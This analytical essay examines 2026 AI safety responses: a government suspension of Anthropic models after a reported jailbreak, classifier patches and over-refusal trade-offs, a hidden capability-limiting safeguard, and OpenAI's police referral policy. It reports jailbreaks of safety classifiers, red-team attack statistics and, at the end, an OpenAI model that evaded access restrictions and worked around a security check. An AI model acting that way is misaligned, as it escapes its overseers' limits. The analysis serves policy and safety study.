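Security researchers worried most about how the order would affect people who defend computer systems. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift it. More than 80 people signed the letter on Sunday, June 14, and nearly 150 had signed by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that the signatories accepted that the models could find flaws and write working attacks, but argued that other models could too. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi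 Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

Many of these people presumably wanted to use the models themselves. Their argument is also weaker for Mythos 5 than for the answers Amazon obtained from Fable 5. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. If so, withdrawing it did deprive defenders of a useful tool, but a bypass that unlocked all its capabilities would also have helped attackers.

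Foreign politicians treated the shutdown as a warning about depending on American technology. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that AI was now as essential as electricity and that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call". It is unclear whether any government has bought less American AI as a result. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that the order undermined the government's own programme for selling American AI abroad (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Harvey (2026) noted in *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* that business buyers also worried that a model they relied on might become unavailable overnight.

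The order may also make companies less willing to tell the government about faults. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that AI companies would become less open with officials. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees there joked that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic. A company that finds the next jailbreak now knows that reporting it to the government could get a partner's product pulled from the market within a day. But Kessler told the House that developers now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution, and this may push some to cooperate before a release.

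### Was the order wrong on what officials knew that evening?

Officials had good reasons to worry on June 12. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a suspension, so its warning deserved more weight than a rival's would have. Other companies had called too. Anthropic had spent two months explaining how much damage a Mythos model could do if misused. If the bypass had unlocked all those abilities, attackers might have used the weekend to break into banks or hospitals, and switching the model off on Monday would not have undone the damage.

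But officials apparently did not know how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic told them that other models could produce the same results. They had no reason to accept this without evidence, but they could have tested it by giving the same software to several public models and comparing the answers. Anthropic had run at least a first version of this test by Friday night, and a government team with Amazon's report could probably have run it over the weekend.

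There was therefore reason to doubt the order that same evening, when the most important objection to it was already available, along with a quick way to test that objection. Stopping the model while somebody ran the test would have been defensible, given how bad the worst case was. The government instead issued an order with no announced end date or conditions for lifting it, and both models were still offline a week after Anthropic had explained why it thought the bypass was minor. The eighteen days of controls are harder to justify than the decision to act on Friday.

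This judgement would change if the government had unpublished evidence. If the NSA had already compared Fable 5 with weaker models and found a large difference, Anthropic's objection would fail. Solid evidence of Chinese access would also be a reason to act, whatever the jailbreak could do. Even then, asking Anthropic about the suspected group would have made sense, since the company could search its records for the group's accounts.

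### Would a narrower order have served?

The ban on foreign nationals was poorly suited to the jailbreak. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and the order as written would have let him keep his access. The order covered foreign spies, but Anthropic already prohibited use from China, and a spy can use an account in somebody else's name. The order stopped everyone only because Anthropic could not block foreign nationals alone.

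Rozenshtein argues that a control on the model's weights alone would have fit more easily into export law but missed ordinary users, who never receive the weights. It would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company might have needed to repair the safeguards. A control on dangerous answers would have been closer to the government's concern. According to a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, the letter named no particular outputs and applied the licence requirement to the models themselves.

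Officials could more easily have treated the two models separately. The bypass concerned safeguards that Fable 5 had and Mythos 5 largely lacked, so it was little evidence of whether Glasswing's partners were trustworthy. If officials suspected one partner, they could have asked Anthropic to close its account, as they had with the South Korean company some weeks before. The remaining US partners could have kept Mythos 5 throughout. The government accepted much the same arrangement on June 26, two weeks later.

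Fable 5 is a harder case. Anthropic could have tried to send every request connected with cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, using its existing fallback, and kept Fable 5 available for other work. This would have spared most users, but it relied on the same kind of classifier that the bypass had just got past, and officials could reasonably have doubted that it would hold. Suspending Fable 5 for everyone would have dealt with that doubt, and the suspension could have been limited to about 72 hours unless CAISI found that the bypass gave attackers something new. If Anthropic's results are right, Fable 5 could have been back by Monday night, about two weeks earlier than it was.

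## What does a quick classifier patch fix, and whom does it block?

Anthropic got Fable 5 back online by training a new safety classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported. The new classifier stopped that technique almost every time, but it also stopped more harmless programming requests than the old one. Quick patches often have this side effect, and how bad it is depends on whether the developer made the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only made it stricter.

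### From a written rule to a blocked request

Building a classifier starts with written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers should follow. Two of these categories cover dual-use requests, which could help either an attacker or a defender.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
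| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts); writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until the company can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find; scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging; secure coding; log analysis; incident response | Allow |

Engineers then turn the rules into training examples, many of them conversations written by a language model, and train a smaller model on these examples. This classifier scores how likely each new conversation is to be harmful. In the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the classifier scores the user's request and then keeps scoring the answer as the main model writes it.

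When a classifier's score passes a chosen cut-off, the system stops the answer or, with Fable 5, triggers the fallback. In most of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic based the cut-off on false alarms. They set it so that a classifier would refuse 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through.

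### Two ways to catch more

A developer can quickly catch more harmful requests by lowering the classifier's cut-off, which means changing one number. If the classifier blocks everything that scores above 80 out of 100, lowering the cut-off to 60 also blocks every request that scores between 60 and 80, including harmless ones. The classifier still ranks requests in the same order, so the developer cannot block only the harmful ones in that range.

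The slow way is to improve the classifier so that it scores harmful requests higher and harmless ones lower. Engineers must find the requests it misclassifies, revise the rules, retrain the classifier and test it again, as Anthropic did over several weeks with its biology classifier.

Two systems can catch about the same share of dangerous material but differ greatly in how much harmless material they block. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how Claude models screen biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 per cent of the toxins and 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 per cent of the toxins, a difference that could be due to chance, but only 6.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 judged no harmless sequence to be dangerous, but it also let every toxin through, so a low false positive rate alone does not show that a screen works. The test measured refusals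 and did not involve adjusting a cut-off, but it shows how much room there can be to separate toxins from harmless sequences more accurately.

Many of the hard cases score close to the cut-off. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) applied a safety fix to three models and measured how far each prompt's score was from the cut-off. On average, the harmful prompts that the fix missed were closer to the cut-off than those it stopped, and the harmless prompts that it newly refused were closer than those the models still answered. Closeness to the cut-off did not explain every error, but it explains why a small change in the cut-off can affect both missed harmful prompts and wrongly refused harmless ones.

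### The June patch

Fable 5's cyber safeguards were already strict. SC Media reported that in Anthropic's automated tests, attacks succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8. The attacker was allowed 400 turns and could go back a step whenever it was blocked. The tasks were mostly simple.

Part of this strength came from the safety margin. Anthropic set the cut-off so low that only requests that looked very clearly safe got through. The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores a little too low. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because a request that a trick gets only slightly past the cut-off was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique reached only into this margin.

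The new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, according to the company, the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic said the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. The published rules are not meant to block debugging, so the patch increased the number of blocks that the company itself would consider mistakes.

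The patch probably didn't prevent much harm. In the same document as the rules, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, on which a technique scores 0 if it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools. If other public models could do everything that Amazon got from Fable 5, as the company reported, the technique scores 0. The patch was valuable mainly because it helped end the suspension. It would have been much more valuable if officials were right that the bypass gave access to the model's full hacking abilities.

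The company loosened the cyber safeguards two months later. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on September 1, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Some of the reduction came from better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests, and some from a rule change that let the model search for software flaws but not write code to exploit them. Anthropic did not separate the two effects. Most of what Amazon had made Fable 5 do in June was finding flaws, and its successor was allowed to do that kind of work less than three months after the government forced Fable 5 offline.

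The next version, Fable 5.2, reduced the blocks further. It blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before.

### Nine more caught, 45,000 more blocked

Harmful requests are rare, so even a small false positive rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A hurried patch raises the share of harmful requests caught from 90 to 99 per cent, but it also raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent.

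| Per day | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |
| Precision (share of blocks that were correct) | 1.8 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

The patch catches nine more harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each extra catch. It is worth having if letting one harmful request through would do more damage than wrongly blocking 5,000 harmless ones.

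If a fallback model answers blocked requests, a wrong block might delay the user by a minute. Users then lose about 83 hours for each extra harmful request caught. If one missed request in a thousand leads to real harm, preventing one such harm takes around 83,000 hours of users' time, or roughly 40 years of one person's work. That much lost time is reasonable for preventing a serious attack on a hospital network, but far too much for preventing an obscene poem. If each wrong block instead stops an automated job and somebody loses an hour, the total is sixty times higher, and it is doubtful that preventing even the hospital attack would justify it.

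Attackers can also try again. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting past the old classifier within ten tries, and would need about a hundred tries for similar odds against the new one. The extra attempts give the company more chances to notice the account and close it. But attempts are not independent. A phrasing that works once will often work again, and the patch then helps less than one would expect from its detection rate.

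Whether a patch is justified also depends on how long it stays in place. On the first day of an attack, a developer may sensibly accept 45,000 wrong blocks because it has nothing better. After two months at that rate, the patch would have made 2.7 million wrong blocks, and by then the developer should have been able to train a more accurate classifier. A hurried patch is easier to justify if the developer has already scheduled work on its replacement.

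### Starting broad and narrowing later

Fable 5 launched with a block on almost all biology questions, which was a very wide safety margin. Requests that could help someone develop a biological weapon often look like medical research. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that separates such work from weapons development takes a long time to build, while one that flags nearly everything about biology is much easier to build because it only has to recognise the subject.

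Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8. Across all subjects, fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback. Anthropic later argued that the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months, including from people who had no interest in biology.

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the broad classifier with one that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help them study, and doctors could get more support with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said the new classifier was better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that the boundary for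 blocking had also been changed to block fewer harmless requests.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful material and dual-use research, but did not publish how much it missed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 85 per cent came from better discrimination and how much from accepting a little more risk. Anthropic has good reasons not to explain exactly where its biology safeguards are weak, but it could still publish the overall detection rate before and after the change.

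Starting with a broad classifier makes sense when missing a harmful request could be catastrophic, a wrongly blocked user still gets a decent answer, and the developer does narrow the classifier later. The biology classifier met all three conditions. Anthropic also required all traffic on Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly so that staff could find and correct false positives.

The argument is weaker for cybersecurity. Programming is one of the main uses of Fable 5, and ordinary debugging can look a lot like searching for a flaw to exploit, so a wide margin interrupts many of the model's best customers. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If those users switch to a model with weaker safeguards,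 the wide margin doesn't make anybody safer.

A developer may also be tempted to hide a safeguard so that it can be released sooner. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust before release, while a hidden one can be narrower. Anthropic gave this reason for hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards at launch, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. It reversed the decision within days. An Anthropic spokesperson also warned Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

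### Patching from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples of a jailbreak a developer needs to patch a classifier. They argued that since no defence had stopped every jailbreak, companies should get better at spotting new ones and blocking them quickly. They gave the defence as few as one successful example of each of six known kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers used these, together with harmless WildChat requests, to retrain a classifier that checked what users typed.

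They tested the result on three language models, including GPT-4o. After a single example of each kind of attack, the classifier stopped 99.6 per cent of new attacks of the same kind that would otherwise have succeeded. For attacks that used an altered version of the method, which the classifier had not seen, the figure was 93.6 per cent. Anthropic's 99 per cent for the June patch was for the reported technique, so the patch may well be less successful against altered versions.

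Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples instead, about 12 per cent of attacks, familiar and altered combined, still succeeded. With 1,000 imitations, that fell to about 1.3 per cent. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to filter out, also worked well against familiar attacks but much less well against altered ones.

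The retrained classifier blocked barely more harmless requests than the original. Peng and colleagues took this as a sign that it had become better at recognising jailbreaks, not just stricter, since they had adjusted its cut-off to keep the refusal rate the same. But they noted that the original classifier had probably never trained on WildChat, so some of the improvement may have come from exposure to that kind of conversation. A company that has already tuned its classifier to its own users would gain less.

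WildChat is also an easy test, because its requests are general, have already been filtered for inappropriate content, and rarely resemble an attack. A patch could leave the refusal rate on such requests unchanged and still block many more programmers, the group the June patch harmed. A developer should therefore test a patch on harmless requests from the people whose work most resembles what the patch is meant to block.

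The experiment counted examples rather than days, so it gives little indication of how long a real patch takes. Anthropic's weeks of work on the June classifier also included reviewing the evidence with the government. Peng and colleagues assumed that a company would find successful jailbreaks by reviewing its records, so some harmful answers would reach users before the patch. They accepted that this may be inadequate where a single answer can cause great harm. The approach suits cases where an attacker needs many answers over a long period, because the company can block the jailbreak before it causes much damage.

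### Better classifiers since 2025

Classifiers now need much less computing power and are somewhat more accurate. Anthropic's 2025 system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic and increased computing use by 23 per cent. Because it checked questions and answers separately, it could miss harm that was visible only when the two were read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that reads the answer alongside the question.

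They then split the job into two stages. In the final version, a check called a probe, which takes very little compute, uses the main model's internal activity to look for signs of harm in every conversation. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe can be oversensitive because the conversations it flags are only checked again. The two checks also tend to make different mistakes, so together they stop more attacks at the same refusal rate.

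Paid attackers tested each system by trying to break it. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
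| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell by a large amount, but refusals fell less than the headline comparison of 0.38 with 0.05 per cent suggests, because the researchers' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent. The evidence that the final system resists attacks better is also thin. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on it. At the older design's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be luck. Experts outside the paid programme also broke a two-stage version that lacked the probe, though only with a lot of effort and automated tools.

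At 0.05 per cent, a service with 10 million requests a day would refuse about 5,000 of them, as in the invented example before its patch. But this system covers a narrow subject that most people never mention. The fallback figure for Fable 5, fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, is not directly comparable because it covers cybersecurity and nearly all of biology and chemistry, and because a session can contain many requests. Still, cybersecurity requests will probably always be harder to classify than requests about nuclear weapons.

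### Whom the mistakes fall on

False positives mostly affect people whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Researchers call the wider problem over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless requests like this one.

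Security staff are badly affected. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often language models refused to help with defensive work. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests to harden a system against attack, 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malware and 18.9 per cent of requests about responding to an incident. They refused no requests to analyse logs, a task whose vocabulary has little in common with that of attacks. The overall meaning of a request predicted refusal well but individual keywords hardly did, so defenders could not have solved the problem by avoiding alarming words.

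Fable 5 had similar trouble at launch. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the system sent his routine incident response and basic forensics work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use.

A developer has to know which layer is causing the mistakes before it can correct them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the two main layers separately for Opus 5, using prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them wrongly. The classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent. The classifier therefore caused about three quarters of the refusals, and retraining the model would have left most of them in place. Ordinary users would see far lower rates, because they rarely write prompts like these.

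*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) proposes a much smaller kind of patch, which works through one neuron in the model. One of the tests it uses, XSTest, has 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, and its score treats refusing a harmless prompt and answering a harmful one as equally bad. This score is useful for comparing methods, but a company should not use it to choose a cut-off, because answering a request for a pathogen design is far worse than refusing to explain how to stop a program, and the harmless requests a company receives outnumber the harmful ones by far more than five to four.

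Outsiders will find it hard to check whether a company has struck a good balance. Anthropic, for example, can retune its classifiers at any time, so any test of a model with them switched on describes a "moving target", as The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* put it. Publishing false positive and detection rates with each change would help, at least for subjects where the figures reveal little sensitive information.

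Some false positives will remain however good the classifier becomes, because a penetration tester and a criminal can type exactly the same request. They differ in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed. Anthropic says it blocks this work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. It verifies users through two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and other verified defenders could get looser safeguards only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. By November the company had expanded both programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

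## Do rules changed in a hurry last?

A company can also respond to a problem by changing its rules about what it permits, what it tells users and what it reports to the authorities. A new rule can take effect within hours because nobody has to retrain a model, but engineers have no standard test for catching a bad one. Anthropic dropped one of Fable 5's rules the day after launch. Rules at OpenAI and at Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, have lasted longer, but there is little evidence that they work.

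### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 listed three subjects on which classifiers would send requests to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The company promised to tell users whenever this happened. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a LessWrong essay, pointed out that the announcement left out a fourth subject, frontier LLM development (building the most advanced language models). That subject appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Fable 5 would still answer requests that seemed to be about it, but deliberately less well and without telling the user.

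*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that wording, the company could alter the user's prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction or add a small set of specially trained weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be about 3,000 requests.

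Anthropic imposed the restriction because it worried about helping other developers build equally risky models with weaker safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026). Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most would ignore that ban. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in slowing its competitors. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit Fast.ai, objected that the company could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

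Anthropic explained the secrecy only when it apologised for it. It said that a hidden safeguard is harder to probe, so the company could aim it narrowly and launch sooner, with few false positives. If a company tells users each time a safeguard fires, an attacker can send many versions of a request, see which ones trigger it and work out how to avoid it. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a method for attacking Anthropic's classifiers this way.

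This argument is reasonable up to a point, but the LessWrong essay asks why, if hiding a safeguard makes it harder to bypass, Anthropic had not hidden the ones for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous.

The critics' main objection was that users could not detect a mistake. For example, a university researcher might ask Fable 5 to speed up a training run and get mediocre code. The problem may be hard, the model may be bad at it, or the classifier may have mistaken the researcher for a competitor. The researcher cannot tell which, so they cannot report an error. Anthropic then loses the complaints that helped it make earlier classifiers more accurate. It could also extend the safeguard to more subjects without anyone outside the company noticing.

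This uncertainty affected far more people than the safeguard itself. The essay's author talked to friends who work on AI safety, and almost none of them could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, so they were reluctant to use the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported a fear that academics could no longer benchmark the model, since a score means little if the model may have been weakened during the test. It also quoted the researcher Nathan Lambert, who called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Using rough numbers, thezvi argued that if people worry about secret weakening in 3 per cent of their queries, that is much worse than openly downgrading 0.3 per cent, ten times the share Anthropic meant to weaken in secret.

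Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, June 10. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, though this would mean more false positives until it improved the classifier. API customers would get a reason for each refusal, and users could report mistakes with a thumbs-down or an appeal form. One commenter on the essay soon reported a downgrade while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper, and said they would not have known without the notice.

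Anthropic kept the new rule when it next corrected the system card, on June 25, although by then it had taken the model offline on the government's orders. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notices but wanted the company to drop the restriction.

Anthropic could probably have avoided the reversal. It interviewed its Claude models about the safeguard during development, and Mythos 5 raised concerns. But outside researchers seem to have learned of the safeguard from page 13. If the company had shown that paragraph to a dozen of them before launch, it would probably have heard the same objections within a day.

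### When should a chatbot company call the police?

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account for breaking the company's usage policy. Staff reviewed and closed the account but did not tell the police. OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement from Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, cites press reports that about a dozen employees looked at the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. It also notes OpenAI's argument that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

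On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then contacted the police. Canadian ministers met the company on February 24 and threatened legislation unless it made changes, The Logic reported. Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that if the company discovered the same account today, it would refer it to the police.

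The main change that lowered OpenAI's threshold must have come before the shooting, not in the sixteen days after it, because O'Leary dated it to "several months ago". OpenAI had asked mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to help refine its criteria. The revised criteria allowed that a user planning violence might never mention the target, means or timing.

This chronology is worse for OpenAI in one way, because if the new criteria covered the account, the company could have applied them to accounts it had already closed, and apparently it did not. A company that loosens a threshold should recheck the borderline cases it decided under the old one, starting with the most serious. OpenAI could have done this by searching the accounts it had banned for violent content, a far smaller job than scanning everybody's chats. Nobody knows whether a referral would have stopped the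 attack.

After the shooting, OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, referrals to local helplines for users in distress, and better detection of banned users who return. The shooter had opened a second account, which the company found only after their name became public.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises an October 30 post in which OpenAI announced more changes. It said ChatGPT would give fewer details about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and would answer more cautiously when recent chats contained warning signs of violence. OpenAI wants to apply those stricter limits to anyone it believes to be under 18, even without such signs. It is working with mental health and violence prevention experts on ways to intervene earlier.

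OpenAI said it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no breakdown and no earlier figure for comparison. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether referrals have risen or how many concerned a real danger. Regular reports should begin in early 2027.

The missing breakdown matters a great deal. If one in every thousand people referred would otherwise have attacked somebody, then at 800 referrals a year the police would receive one such person's name every fifteen months, along with the names of about 999 people who would not have. Many people would accept that if officers handled the visits carefully, but few would if the true share were one in a hundred thousand.

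British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 21, 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the case depends on a duty to warn the police that no court has applied to an AI company. The suit also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised (*OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, Tech Times UK, 2026), but no court has tested either claim.

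### Character.AI's ban for minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25, and that until then it would limit how long they could chat each day (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Over the previous year, a growing number of families had sued the company, alleging that its characters had harmed their children, and lawmakers were also pressing it to act.

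The company took about a year to decide and then gave 27 days' notice. If the chats were dangerous enough to ban, four more weeks of them carried some risk. But stopping suddenly was risky too. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that children who lost an AI companion too quickly might harm themselves. The warning was about the November timetable, so even four weeks may have been too short for the most attached users. Cutting the hours first was probably still better than ending the chats overnight. It is unclear whether the company asked any clinicians about the schedule.

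Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would check ages. A child who passes for an adult keeps access to the chats without the protections meant for minors.

The ban took effect on the promised date, according to a guide to the app from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. It is much less clear whether the ban has made children safer. There seem to be no public figures on how many minors the age checks missed, how many moved to other chatbots, or how the heaviest users fared in the weeks after they lost access, all of which would be needed to judge.

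### Rules written after one shocking case

A machine learning model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Similarly, a rule written in response to one shocking case can fit that case too closely to cover the next one.

Some of OpenAI's promises look overfitted. A direct contact for Canadian police helps only with dangerous users who live in Canada. Better detection of returning users is more general, since anyone can open a second account.

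The referral criteria are harder to judge. They seem to predate the shooting, so nobody can have written them to fit it. That makes OpenAI's assurance that they would now cover the account somewhat more convincing, but the people who gave it already knew what the account's owner had done. A better test would be to give reviewers a mix of old flagged accounts, without telling them what the owners later did, and count how many they would refer.

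Other rules are too broad. The limits on answers about past mass attacks apply regardless of why someone is asking, so they also restrict historians, journalists and teachers. Character.AI's ban takes open-ended chat away from many teenagers who had not been harmed, but if the age checks work, it is easier to enforce than a rule about particular kinds of conversation.

The usual reply is that companies would not have changed these rules without the shocking cases, and events mostly support it. Anthropic considered both secrecy and openness before the launch, chose secrecy, and changed its mind only after a public outcry. Character.AI acted after a year of lawsuits. Canadian ministers got written commitments from OpenAI two days after meeting with the company. OpenAI's looser referral criteria are an exception, since it apparently adopted them before Tumbler Ridge, though an earlier incident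 may have prompted the change.

A shocking case is therefore a good reason to reopen a rule, but it doesn't reliably show where the new threshold should be. The Tumbler Ridge case revealed one false negative, with terrible consequences. If police visit a harmless teenager because OpenAI's staff misread a chat, the public will probably never hear about it, so most of the pressure on the company is to report more chats.

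### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

One remedy is to set an end date when the rule is made. None of the three companies announced one for its main rule. OpenAI promised to reassess its automated detection thresholds "periodically", without saying when. Anthropic said it would keep the period of extra false positives as short as possible. Character.AI's limit on chat time had an end date, but only because the full ban was due to replace it.

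If nobody acts, a rule with an expiry date lapses, so whoever wants to keep it has to make the case again. A rule with only a review date stays in force until someone changes it, and a busy company can easily postpone the review.

Expiry dates suit restrictions that inconvenience many people and are easy to restore. For example, OpenAI could let its limits on answers about past attacks lapse after six months unless staff can show that the limits are useful. An expiry date would be dangerous for the looser police referral criteria, because if they lapsed through an oversight, staff would return to the threshold under which they closed the Tumbler Ridge account and told nobody. The ban on open-ended chat for minors also needs a review rather than an expiry date, because a missed deadline would put children back into the chats without anyone deciding that this was safe.

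Attacks are too rare for a six-month review of police referrals to show whether the criteria prevent them. But at the current rate the review would cover about 400 referrals. If the police reported back on each one, the reviewers could estimate how often the police found grounds for concern to within about five percentage points. The reviewers should also look at a sample of flagged accounts that staff decided not to refer, since those accounts would include any errors like the one in June 2025.

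An expiry date would not have improved Fable 5's hidden safeguard much. Users could not report its mistakes, so after three months Anthropic would have known little more about its false positives than on the first day. The company kept Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, so staff could have checked flagged requests by hand, but they could not have asked users what they were working on without revealing the safeguard.

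## What does slower review find that a quick fix misses?

OpenAI spent weeks on three faults in 2026. An internal model ignored limits during long tasks, a group of AI agents broke into another company's systems, and a new version of OpenAI's best model did worse on safety tests than the old one. The break-in allows the most direct comparison between quick and slow responses, because OpenAI first tried a quick fix, which failed the same day.

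### The long-running model

OpenAI designed the first model to work alone for very long periods, and in May it disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company allowed its staff limited, monitored use of the model.

In one task, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, which OpenAI uses for internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. This did no obvious harm, but if the post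 had contained private data, closing it would have been too late.

In another task, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and told the user it had done so. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

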